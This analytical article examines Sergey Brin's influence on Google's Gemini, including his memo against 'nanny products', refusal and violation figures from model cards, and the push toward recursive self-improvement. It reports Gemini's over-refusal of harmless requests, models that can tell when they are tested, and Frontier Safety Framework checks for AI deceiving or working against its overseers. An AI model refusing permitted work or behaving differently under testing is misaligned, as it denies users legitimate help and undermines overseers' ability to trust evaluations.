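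In August 2024 Google hired Shazeer back as part of a deal to license Character.AI's technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the deal cost about $2.7 billion. Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led the work on the first version. The first Gemini models had used a method he invented in 2019 to make transformers run more efficiently, even though he was running a competitor at the time of their development.

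Press reports say that Brin helped persuade Shazeer to return. These reports are weaker evidence than a direct account from either man, but they fit what employees had said about Brin and hiring a year earlier. Brin also admires Shazeer. At Stanford he said that Noam "came up with" the transformer, which was generous to Shazeer, who had seven co-authors on the paper that introduced it.

Why Shazeer left matters more here than who brought him back. If he left because Google wouldn't release his chatbot, the company lost a leading researcher as well as a head start by being cautious.

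### "Too timid"

Brin made much the same point in September 2024 at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of the All-In podcast. He said that he was at Google "pretty much every day" and that the company had been "too timid" to deploy its language models. He acknowledged that it had reasons for caution, since the models made mistakes and produced embarrassing output, but he thought they were powerful enough to be worth releasing anyway.

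At Stanford, Brin also said that Google had "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer paper by not taking the discovery seriously enough or putting enough computing power behind it. He said Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", he said, and he congratulated the company on its insight.

There is good evidence that Google feared embarrassment. By the time ChatGPT came out, Google had offered LaMDA to a few people, and the *Times* thought it could rival ChatGPT. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, employees asked Pichai and Dean at a staff meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. They replied that Google had similar technology, but that moving too fast was a greater "reputational risk" for a company so much larger than OpenAI. The newsletter hi, tech. quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun,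 then at Meta, as saying that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose" from systems that make things up.

Brin describes a fear of looking foolish, which has little to do with existential risk. A Google slide presentation that the *Times* saw listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. Brin mentioned "doom and gloom forecasts" at Stanford only to say that people were getting great use out of AI anyway, and that it was still dumb enough for them to keep supervising it.

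His explanation leaves out an obvious commercial motive. Google's search business was worth $149 billion, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links and ads. A company might delay a chatbot for that reason even if the chatbot never said anything dumb. No public document shows that Google's managers reasoned this way, but it would be surprising if none of them did.

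Brin also says "we" without saying who was in charge. He and Page ran Alphabet for about two and a half years after the transformer paper, so they were responsible for the underinvestment during that time. Brin also mentioned that Ilya Sutskever had gone to OpenAI, but Sutskever left Google in 2015, before the transformer existed, so neglect of it can't explain his departure.

When Brin complained about computing power, he must have meant that Google didn't use enough of it to train larger language models, because the company wasn't short of it. He said that Google had been designing its own AI chips for about 12 years and had long had enormous data centers. Later in the talk he told a student that better algorithms had contributed more to AI over the past decade than scaling had, and he called computing power the dessert that comes after the main course and the vegetables. If he is right,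 Google already had the more important part, the algorithm, in 2017. It probably failed to turn that into a popular product more because it was reluctant to release one than because it lacked chips.

### The Gemini image failure

In February 2024 Google added a feature to the Gemini app that made pictures, including pictures of people. Users soon found that some of the pictures were historically inaccurate. When asked for a German soldier from 1943, it produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It made similar mistakes with America's founding fathers, and it sometimes refused to make pictures of white people.

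The trouble began when Google tuned the feature to show a range of people, in order to correct a bias in image models. These models learn from existing pictures, in which most chief executives, for example, are white men, so a request for a chief executive with no other details tends to produce a white man. Showing a range of people works well for a request such as "someone walking a dog", which could describe anybody. But a request for a German soldier from 1943 implies a lot about the person's appearance without stating it.

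Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google Search, explained in a company blog post that the tuning had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive. He didn't give technical details, so outsiders can't tell exactly how Google had done the tuning.

Google stopped the app from making pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature. It did not begin to restore this ability until the end of August, starting with paying users.

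On 2 March Brin took questions at AGI House, as transcribed in *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (2024). He admitted that Google had messed up the image feature, and said this was mainly because it hadn't tested the feature thoroughly. He thought people were right to be upset. He also said that Google hadn't intended Gemini's answers to lean left, as they did in many cases, and hadn't fully worked out why they did.

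Google had done a good deal of general testing on the app. The Gemini paper reports that 164 Google testers submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, or about nine each. Tens of thousands of employees also tried it, sending 100,000 queries in the first 14 hours. These figures don't show how often anyone asked for a picture of a historical person. Testers looking for offensive stereotypes might not have thought to check whether the correction for them had gone too far.

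### Timid or hasty?

One could argue instead that Google's trouble after ChatGPT came from rushing. The best evidence is the launch of Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google to make its large language models available to users* (2023) reported that Pichai told investors on 2 February 2023 that people would be able to use Google's language models in the coming weeks and months. He announced Bard four days later.

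Google's own advertisement for Bard included a false answer from Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press noticed the error. Google had chosen the example itself, before the public could use Bard. An employee could have caught the error with a quick search, and excessive caution can't explain why nobody did.

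The slides that the *Times* saw are also evidence that Google lowered its standards in these months. They listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the planned chatbot version of search. For other products Google set "a lower bar", and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it. One proposed measure was to block certain words. The image feature failed a year later because of a similarly blunt fix.

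Brin can answer that the earlier delay caused the rush. If Google had released LaMDA as an experiment in 2021, when the public expected little of chatbots, a mistake about a telescope would probably have hurt it far less. ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes and was still a huge success. The damage to Google didn't last, either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* that by December 2025 OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own. Pichai and Dean were right that mistakes would hurt Google more than they hurt OpenAI, but they may have overestimated how long the damage would last.

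The two readings are compatible because they mostly apply to different years. Google was slow to release chatbots before November 2022 and careless with some releases afterwards. The image failure involved both faults. Google tuned the feature to avoid one kind of embarrassment, then launched it without checking whether the tuning caused another. More testing would probably have helped, but being bolder would not.

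The phrase "too timid" blurs this distinction, because how long a company waits to release a product doesn't determine how well it tests it. Brin seems to understand this about his own work. When another Stanford student asked how to avoid repeating past mistakes, he brought up Google Glass, the computerized glasses he had launched with a skydiving stunt. He said he had tried to sell them before they were polished or cheap enough, and that once expectations start to snowball, a team has to deliver by a certain date whether or not the product is ready.

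That fairly describes Google in early 2023, when it had made promises to investors and scheduled a press event. But Brin didn't apply the lesson to Bard or the image feature. By February 2025, when he complained to staff about "nanny products", he seemed more worried about too much caution than too little testing.

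## What did Brin's February 2025 memo ask for, and what changed afterwards?

In a February 2025 memo, Sergey Brin told the researchers building Gemini that they could win the race to AGI if they worked longer hours, moved faster and stopped making "nanny products". Google is not publicly known to have made his 60-hour week a rule. It trained its next models to refuse fewer requests, and those models broke its content rules more often in automated tests, though later models seem to have reversed much of that increase. Over the same period, Google added safeguards against the most severe harms. No public evidence shows that the memo caused any of these changes.

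### The memo

Futurism reported that Brin sent the memo on a Wednesday, which would have been 26 February. The *New York Times* first reported the story that week, and The Verge then published the full text in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. The two outlets quote the same sentences, so the memo is very probably genuine.

Hundreds of people at Google DeepMind received the memo. None of them formally worked for Brin, who had a seat on Alphabet's board but no executive post. Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory and would normally have sent a message like this.

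Brin began by saying that two years of work on Gemini had gone well but that competition had "accelerated immensely" and "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had everything it needed to win if it could "turbocharge" its efforts. The rest of the memo lists ways to do that.

Brin made Gemini's programming skill the top priority because, he wrote, "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself." Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for a period in which AI improves so fast that people may struggle to keep up. Brin expected humans to help a great deal at first. He wanted Gemini to be especially good at Google's internal code, so that the staff could become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists by using their own AI. This was a plan for recursive self-improvement, written more than a year before he said at AGI House that the Gemini team was doing something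 similar. He didn't mention how people would keep control of the process.

Brin complained about wasted time, such as waiting 20 minutes to run a bit of code on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centers. He wanted researchers to try many ideas in small experiments and scale up only those that kept working. He warned that people who work only at large scale tend to make minor tweaks and tune their models to the tests. He also asked for simple solutions. He didn't want anyone to train a separate model for a task if a written instruction to an existing model would work, and ideally Google would have a single model for all uses.

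Brin wanted clear responsibilities, internal tools that worked, and as few reporting lines as possible across countries, cities and buildings. The last of these was awkward for a laboratory run largely from London. He recommended being in the office "at least every week day" and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity".

The memo ended with "No punting". In Google's slang, a product punts when it declines or deflects a user's request. Brin wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that the company needed to make capable products and trust its users. He didn't say which filters he wanted to remove, and he didn't mention safety testing.

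### Sixty hours a week

Brin treated 60 hours a week as a limit as well as a target, warning that people who worked much longer "can burn out or lose creativity". He was harsher about the small number who did the bare minimum, calling them unproductive and demoralizing to everyone else.

He based this on his own experience and offered no data. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), by the Stanford economist John Pencavel, re-examines a famous set of data on long hours from British munitions factories in the First World War. Its main evidence is 122 weekly records of hours and output, mostly from 1916, for about 100 women on moderately heavy work, 40 women on light work, 56 men on heavy work and 15 teenage boys. Their working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

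Output rose in proportion to hours worked up to 49 hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers who worked 70 hours produced about as much as those who worked 56.

These results support Brin more than people who cite the study against long hours might expect. Suppose the value of an extra hour falls steadily from its full amount at 49 hours to nothing at 63, which is roughly the curve Pencavel drew. A 60-hour week then yields about 39% more output than a 40-hour week, for 50% more hours. Total output is close to its maximum at 60 hours. But output per hour was highest at 49, and the last four hours of a 60-hour week add less than 3%, so an employer would get almost the same output from a 56-hour week.

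The curve is also less certain than it looks. Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* quotes a simpler estimate from the published version of the study: 1% more hours above the threshold went with only about 0.17% more output. On that estimate, going from 49 to 60 hours would add about 3.5% to output, compared with 14% on the curve, and the true effect could be zero.

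In January 1916 the British government's committee on munitions workers recommended a maximum of 60 hours a week for women, girls and boys, and 65 to 67 for men. By 1918 it had decided that these limits were too high and that factories could cut hours further without losing output. Pencavel's analysis broadly supports the committee. He also found that going without a day of rest reduced the week's output by about 10%, even when total hours stayed the same. Workers produced slightly more in a 48-hour week with Sunday off than in a 70-hour week without it. Futurism took Brin's "at least" as a hint that good employees should come in on some weekends too. Pencavel's findings suggest that working a seventh day would be a bad idea.

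Pencavel acknowledges that his sample is small and that wartime workers may have hidden their tiredness or pushed through it. The records also left out people who fell ill from overwork, which makes long hours look less harmful than they were. He expects the threshold to vary from job to job. A modern study of call centers, which Soon summarizes, found no threshold, and 1% more hours in a day went with about 0.9% more calls.

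AI research is very different from making shells or handling phone calls. A tired researcher can set a project back, because a mistake in a large training run wastes an enormous amount of computing and other people's time. But researchers spend some of their hours waiting for results, and those who love a problem may think about it all evening whatever the office rules are. Nobody can count a researcher's output the way a factory counts shells, so the munitions data can't confirm or refute Brin's number.

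They do raise a doubt about how long anyone could sustain those hours. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel examined the idea that a long week leaves too little time to recover and so reduces output in the following weeks. Three months after the memo, Brin said that AGI would probably arrive around 2030. On that timeline, the memo's "final race" would last about five years.

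Brin's advice on the office also went further than Google's rule, which was three days a week. In *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, Ma (2025) cites the *Times* as saying the memo didn't signal a change in that rule. Google later told some teams to come in more often but wouldn't tell Ma which ones. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) still described Brin's hours and office days as recommendations. Even without a policy requiring it, researchers may have felt pressure to work late after reading that a founder finds short hours demoralizing, but no published figures show how many worked late.

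### Two meanings of "less cautious"

A chatbot can make the mistake of refusing a harmless request or granting a harmful one. Google can reduce both mistakes if the chatbot gets better at telling these requests apart, but otherwise reducing one means accepting more of the other. A drop in refusals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether harmful answers also changed.

Most of the filters people complain about apply to everyday content, such as a hateful speech a novelist wants for a villain or a medical question the model treats as too sensitive. "Nanny" is a fair word for a product that blocks these, since it protects adults from things they can judge for themselves. Wrongly blocking or allowing such content is usually tolerable.

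Trusting users is a poor policy when the potential harm is severe, as when someone wants help making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. One malicious user in many millions could be enough, and the victims would be other people. Refusals are only part of the protection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes monitoring and closing accounts after launch, restricting access to trusted users, and testing by outsiders.

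Brin was probably thinking of everyday content, because "nanny" and "punt" both suggest an annoying product more than a dangerous one. The Verge read him more broadly and said he seemed to be pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails. His wording allows either reading, so an employee eager to please him would have had to guess which guardrails he wanted removed.

### Gemini 2.5

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, about a month after the memo, and called it its most capable model yet. It came without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said the omission broke commitments Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

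The card appeared later in April, and an expert on AI governance called it meager, according to Fortune. Google promised a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, a critic of the change, worried that specialized versions of a model, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, might not get published results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original. Google would reduce this problem if it managed to build the single model Brin wanted.

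In the 9 May version of its model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), Google DeepMind still put off the detailed report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Google had published the report by 26 June, roughly three months after the launch. For weeks, people used the model while outsiders had no way to check Google's testing, though the delay doesn't prove that Google tested late or badly. Fortune described Meta's card for Llama 4 as similarly thin, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

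Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), which covers a smaller and cheaper model, gives the clearest sign of a change in Gemini's behavior. Google compared the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using automated tests of whether each model's answers broke Google's content policies on hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, dangerous instructions, child abuse and bad medical advice.

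A preview version from 17 April broke the rules more often than 2.0 Flash, by 4.1 percentage points on text prompts and 9.6 points on prompts with images. The final version was worse, at 8.7 and 12.9 points. If 2.0 Flash had broken the rules on 10 of every 100 text prompts, the final version would have done so on nearly 19. Google didn't publish the starting rate, so readers can't tell whether the violations doubled or rose by a tenth.

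Google explained that it had trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions better and give fewer unhelpful responses, and that new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones had wrongly refused. The score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Google's staff also read the flagged answers and concluded that the failures were overwhelmingly either false alarms by the automated test or "not egregious". They found mostly sexual or hateful content that users had explicitly asked for, often in creative work such as historical fiction.

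This is believable, because a model that agrees to write a bigot's dialogue will set off a hate speech detector. But Google didn't say how many false alarms there were. If they were common, they should have affected the older model's score too, so they could explain the increase only if the new model's answers triggered them more often.

Google also had evaluators outside the development team run separate tests, using prompts withheld from the developers so that nobody could train the model to pass them. These evaluators found 2.5 Flash similar to its predecessor on content policies, including child safety. That is the best evidence in Google's favor, though the evaluators also worked under Google's process and the model card gives no figures for their tests. The most reasonable conclusion is that Gemini did become more permissive about everyday content, and that the most harmful content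 probably didn't become much easier to get.

Brin would have been pleased that Google listed tone as Gemini 2.5 Flash's main safety limitation and admitted that the model could still come across as "preachy".

### The later models

Starting with the next generation, Google reported both how often its models refused borderline requests without good reason and how often they broke the rules. The table adds four cards to the 2.5 Flash card: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The figures are changes in percentage points from the previous model, so a negative number is an improvement.

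| Model | Card | Compared with | Text violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 | Not reported |
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 0 | +0.84 |

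The most important change came with Gemini 3 Flash, whose unjustified refusals fell by 10.4 points while its violations also fell, so Google made the model less of a nanny without making it break more rules. Unjustified refusals then rose slightly with each release. These numbers show no sign that Brin's complaint was still driving the work in 2026, although Google described the refusal rates as low throughout.

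Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable, so adding up the changes in the text column is unreliable. The total would put 3.7 Flash only about 1.5 points worse than 2.0 Flash. The image results look less reassuring, since only 2.3 of the 12.9 points lost were recovered.

Google reported similar results for its bigger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model did better than Gemini 3 Pro on safety and tone overall, with unjustified refusals still low. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, also improved on safety, tone and refusals, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. But thezvi noticed that Google switched between two older models as the baseline, so that Argon always came out ahead. A company can show steady progress without lying if it chooses its own tests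 and baselines.

Google's model documentation also improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated the month of the model's release, and Google said it contained more essential information than earlier cards. Argon's card is 14 pages long, and the accompanying safety report is 217. The improvement looks like a response to the criticism of Gemini 2.5, though new laws and more dangerous models would also have given Google reason to improve its documentation.

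### Safeguards against severe harm

Google DeepMind's policy on the most dangerous abilities is its Frontier Safety Framework. It sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes extra precautions. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to detect when a model is nearing one of these levels.

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the Framework, dated May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The February 2025 version came out three weeks before Brin's memo, so it can't have been a response to the memo. According to Google DeepMind (2025), that version added recommended security levels for preventing model theft, a more consistent procedure for deciding on precautions before release, and an approach for dealing with AI that deliberately deceives the people overseeing it.

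The two later versions are better evidence that the memo didn't lead Google to abandon this work. Under the September version, Google DeepMind assessed whether Gemini 3 Pro could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation of people, and took an exploratory look at whether the model might work against its overseers. The newsletter frontierrisk points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the April 2026 revision was the only one Google released without an announcement.

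Google's test results are better evidence of what it did than its policy is, because a policy shows only what a company intends, and a longer one is not necessarily stricter. In June 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level. By August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the critical levels. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google decided that this fell short of the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model toward certain details. thezvi reports that Google could no longer rule out that Argon had reached some of its thresholds.

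Google tightened its safeguards as these results got worse. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it strengthened protections against people who try to trick the model into helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and also trained the model to refuse fewer beneficial requests. These aims are compatible, and pursuing both is roughly what "No punting" would mean on a sensible reading.

By late 2026, Google trusted some users enough to remove filters from its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it chose those users and made everyone else wait. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google first gave the model only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders while it worked on the guardrails. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu as saying that those defenders, and Google's own teams, would get it without cyber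 guardrails.

The Framework also covers the ability at the top of Brin's memo, automating AI research. Google tests whether its models could greatly speed up this research or do it without people, and treats either as a critical level that calls for precautions. In August 2026 it found that Gemini 3.7 Flash was below the alert threshold because the model could complete single coding tasks but couldn't link them into a whole research project without human help. Brin had asked the Gemini team to move toward that threshold as fast as it could. The Framework allows Google to build such models if it takes the right precautions, so the memo didn't breach it. But if staff succeed in building them, the safety team's work will be harder.

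Google found that 3.7 Flash could tell when it was being tested, and thezvi writes that Argon was much more aware of it. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would, and nobody yet knows how much this affects the scores on any of these tests.

### Did the memo cause any of this?

The case for the memo's influence rests mainly on timing. Seven weeks after Brin told the Gemini team to stop punting on questions, Google had a preview of a model it had trained to punt less. Brin also held a quarter of Alphabet's votes, and the people training the model had read his memo.

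But Google had wanted fewer needless refusals for at least a year. After the 2024 image failure, it admitted that Gemini had been more cautious than intended. Earlier in February 2025, before Brin's memo, it had also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Seven weeks is also a short time, and much of the work on Gemini 2.5 Flash had probably begun before Brin wrote, since its training data ran up to January 2025. He could have affected the last stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds to requests, but they may have already decided to reduce needless refusals. The late model card is even harder to blame on him, since he didn't mention documentation and rival companies were cutting back on it in the same weeks.

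Better evidence of the memo's effect would come from inside Google, but none of the following is public. A dated record showing that the team changed its targets for refusals after 26 February, and gave the memo as the reason, would be strong evidence. A named employee from the post-training team or from Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal body that decided on the release of 2.5 Flash, could say whether anyone there cited Brin's memo as an argument. Scores on a single unchanged test, for Gemini models from before and after the memo and for rival models from the same months, would help separate Brin's effect from the industry-wide trend.

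My best guess is that the memo encouraged work Google was already doing on everyday refusals. For severe harms, even the timing gives no reason to suspect that the memo weakened safeguards, because Google's published safeguards grew after it.

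## How much influence does Brin have over Gemini in 2026?

Sergey Brin has considerable influence over Gemini in 2026, although he has no executive title and Google won't discuss his role. Current and former employees, speaking anonymously, say that he directs scarce computing power to his priorities and gets past approvals that slow other people. Only one source connects him to the rise of Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August. Brin's main cause is recursive self-improvement (RSI), and in October he said that Google was starting to achieve it. Google's safety report found that AI was writing most of the laboratory's code but had not significantly sped up its research.

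### From the April town hall to the August reorganization

Google caught up with its rivals when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon moved ahead again. In April 2026, while Anthropic was previewing a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin spoke to hundreds of Google DeepMind employees at a town hall. He urged them to move faster, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. Two people said he had spent recent months telling key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

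Brin reportedly also sent a memo that month about closing the gap in coding agents, AI systems that write, run and fix programs with little help. The memo is harder to assess than the one he sent in February 2025, which The Verge published in full. Reuters says only that other outlets had already covered his push on coding.

Brin had also put programming first in the 2025 memo, but fourteen months later Gemini was still behind at it. Two of Reuters' sources blamed a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders, which left fewer resources for areas such as coding. If Brin could direct Gemini's resources as he pleased, coding should not have lacked them. His influence may have grown since then, or Google may have improved quickly while its rivals improved faster, but the episode is still a good reason not to exaggerate his power.

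By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months. Two people told Reuters that internal tests had shown it lagging behind rivals in coding and other areas. Google announced the model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

Kantrowitz reports in *Sundar Pichai* that Pichai later said Google had taken longer over Argon than over its other models because of its capabilities, and had made sure to test it safely. He wasn't answering a question about the two-month delay, so he didn't contradict Reuters' sources. Google may have needed extra time first to improve the model and then to test it. But as chief executive, Pichai had an incentive to emphasize the testing rather than the delay.

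Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the reorganization on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis stepped down as the laboratory's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His deputy, Kavukcuoglu, took over, but not as chief executive. Hindustan Times gives his titles as senior vice president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the laboratory. The spokesperson's statement is the clearest public account of who is in charge, and it doesn't mention Brin.

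Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, left at the same time to found a startup together. Dean had been at Google for 27 years. Three sources told Reuters that teams under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research that didn't directly help train Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to the departing leaders' teams or projects, and some staff worried that the lab would now choose more of its work for commercial reasons.

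Most employees learned of the change when the public did. At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told them that daily work would stay the same and that Kavukcuoglu would remain in charge of Gemini. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two sources. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the announcement.

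### How a founder gets his way without a title

Brin's most useful power probably concerns chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but doesn't have as many as it would like for training its models, running its products and serving its cloud customers. Even the Gemini team has to compete for them. smartmania.cz's *Sergey Brin se vrátil do Googlu*, which retells a September report by Business Insider, says that a team must submit a formal request and get executives' approval. Two sources told Business Insider that teams also do work for other groups in exchange for their chips.

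Under that system, a team with a good idea can lose weeks looking for the resources to try it. Someone who can recommend the idea directly to the executives is therefore valuable, even if he can't approve the request himself. One source told Reuters that Brin had used the implicit power of a co-founder to push resources toward particular areas, including RSI.

Brin also works close to the people who make the decisions. JawaPos' *Campur Tangan Sergey Brin Makin Besar di Gemini* (2026), another account of the Business Insider report, describes him working with several of Gemini's technical leaders in a small kitchen in Gradient Canopy, a Google building in Mountain View. Pichai reportedly drops in several times a week. The group can settle important questions about Gemini there faster than through the usual channels.

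Eight current and former employees told Business Insider that Brin had become more influential because he could marshal resources and cut through bureaucracy. Kavukcuoglu has clearer authority in the hierarchy, but a former senior employee who compared the two said Brin can clear obstacles in a way nobody else can because he founded the company.

Some people at Google see this as a remedy for problems dating from the 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had been closer to Google's products, while DeepMind preferred long-term research. A former employee described a conflict between ten-year research bets and the need to win a race over the next three to six months. A founder can settle such disputes when leaders of equal rank can't, but he will also tend to favor his own priorities, and staff may find it hard to argue with him.

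Brin reportedly weighs in on model sizes, release dates and possible routes to AGI. A bigger model is usually more capable but needs more chips to train and run. An early release date can force a team to drop features or shorten its tests. Neither account of the Business Insider report gives an example of Brin changing a size or a date, so it isn't clear how often Kavukcuoglu's team follows his advice.

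One Reuters source said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, but didn't claim that Brin chose him for the job. A founder's support can help an executive long before any promotion, because colleagues who know about it are less likely to resist him.

Little evidence supports a further claim, that Brin stopped a chip project called Frozen. The Information's *Google Frozen V2* reported in July 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google was working on a chip with the blueprint of its Gemini model built in. Ordinary AI chips can run many models. Tech Brew says that Frozen could be six to ten times more efficient than Google's latest AI chips and might be ready in 2028, but would commit Google to a single model.

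Brin would have had a sensible reason to oppose it. If he expects AI to help redesign Gemini every few months, he might not want to build a chip around a design that could be outdated before the chip is ready. But this only makes the claim plausible. Google hasn't confirmed that the project exists, and neither JawaPos nor smartmania.cz mentions it in its account of Business Insider's reporting on Brin.

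The table lists how many unnamed people stand behind each of the main claims.

| Claim | Reported by | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Brin urged key staff to go all in on Gemini | Reuters | Two |
| Brin told an April town hall to move faster | Reuters | One |
| Google delayed its flagship by two months after poor test results | Reuters | Two |
| Brin backed Kavukcuoglu | Reuters | One |
| Brin pushed resources toward RSI | Reuters | One |
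| Brin has become more influential and can cut through bureaucracy | Business Insider, via JawaPos | Eight |
| Teams trade work for chips | Business Insider, via smartmania.cz | Two |
| Brin weighs in on model size and release dates | Business Insider, via smartmania.cz | Number not given |
| Google is developing the Frozen chip | The Information | Two |

Reuters interviewed seven people and Business Insider eight, but some of them may have spoken to both, so there may be fewer than fifteen separate sources. The general claim that Brin is influential is well supported, but the specific claims about what he did have much less support, and more than one of them may come from the same person. This is to be expected, since hundreds of employees can see that Brin is in the building and that leaders gather around him, while very few hear what he says to Pichai about chips.

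Google declined to make Brin available for an interview or to answer Reuters' questions about his recent involvement, the changes to DeepMind's structure and its staff's concerns. Brin confirmed a little of this at AGI House in June, when he said that he often prodded the teams and called himself something of a troublemaker.

### Brin's push or Pichai's strategy?

The August reorganization may have had much more to do with Pichai than with Brin. Pichai had been giving Kavukcuoglu more responsibility for over a year. In 2025 he made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, responsible for building Gemini into products across the company. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View for the job and began reporting to Pichai. Five sources told Reuters that by August 2026 he had been overseeing the development of Gemini models for more than a year. Four said other DeepMind leaders had lost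 influence as he became the central figure in Gemini's direction.

He was also better placed than Hassabis to help Google make money from its models. Before he moved, he was already the main contact between DeepMind and Google Cloud, the division that earns most of Google's AI revenue by selling computing and AI to other companies. Google Cloud's leaders had quarreled with DeepMind over chips and expected his appointment to ease the tension. Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought in new revenue, according to an earlier Reuters investigation, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Hassabis had also been less involved in managing Gemini since shortly after it began in 2023.

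All of this would explain the reorganization even if Brin had not been involved at Google that year. Pichai promoted an executive who was already doing most of the job and who got on with the part of the company that funds that work. The transfer of nontechnical staff to Google's corporate structure also looks like ordinary integration, which Google has pursued at DeepMind since buying it in 2014.

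Brin may still have helped. He and Pichai both wanted Gemini to catch up, and both would have found one powerful leader in Mountain View easier to work with than several who disagreed. Reuters linked the changes to both Alphabet's commercial strategy and its effort to build the best model. These goals overlap because businesses pay for good coding agents, and researchers can use the same agents to build the next model.

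The goals conflict when there aren't enough chips, since Google can't sell customers computing power that its researchers are using. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" to support frontier model development, and said of working at the frontier, "We won't do it any other way." Brin would have liked the decision to forgo revenue, but Pichai described it as his own long-standing policy.

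A dated record of a dispute between Pichai and Brin would help to separate their influence. For example, it would be strong evidence of Brin's power if Pichai had planned to give a large group of chips to Google Cloud but gave them to an RSI team after Brin objected. No such case is public. On the available evidence, Pichai's strategy better explains who runs Google DeepMind, and Brin's influence is easier to see in what the lab works on.

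### Brin's claim about recursive self-improvement

In mid-October 2026, Google published a video discussion of how it had built Gemini 4 Argon. In it, Brin said Google was starting to enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to JawaPos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), he said researchers and AI models were now working side by side to make the next version of the model. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that he compared the start of RSI to stepping onto a treadmill.

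Brin offered the recent Flash models as evidence. He expected Google to be a couple of models ahead of Argon by the time people saw the video. Business Insider had reported that Google employees were already testing a model called Carbon. Some of them thought it was as good at programming as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody outside Google has checked this.

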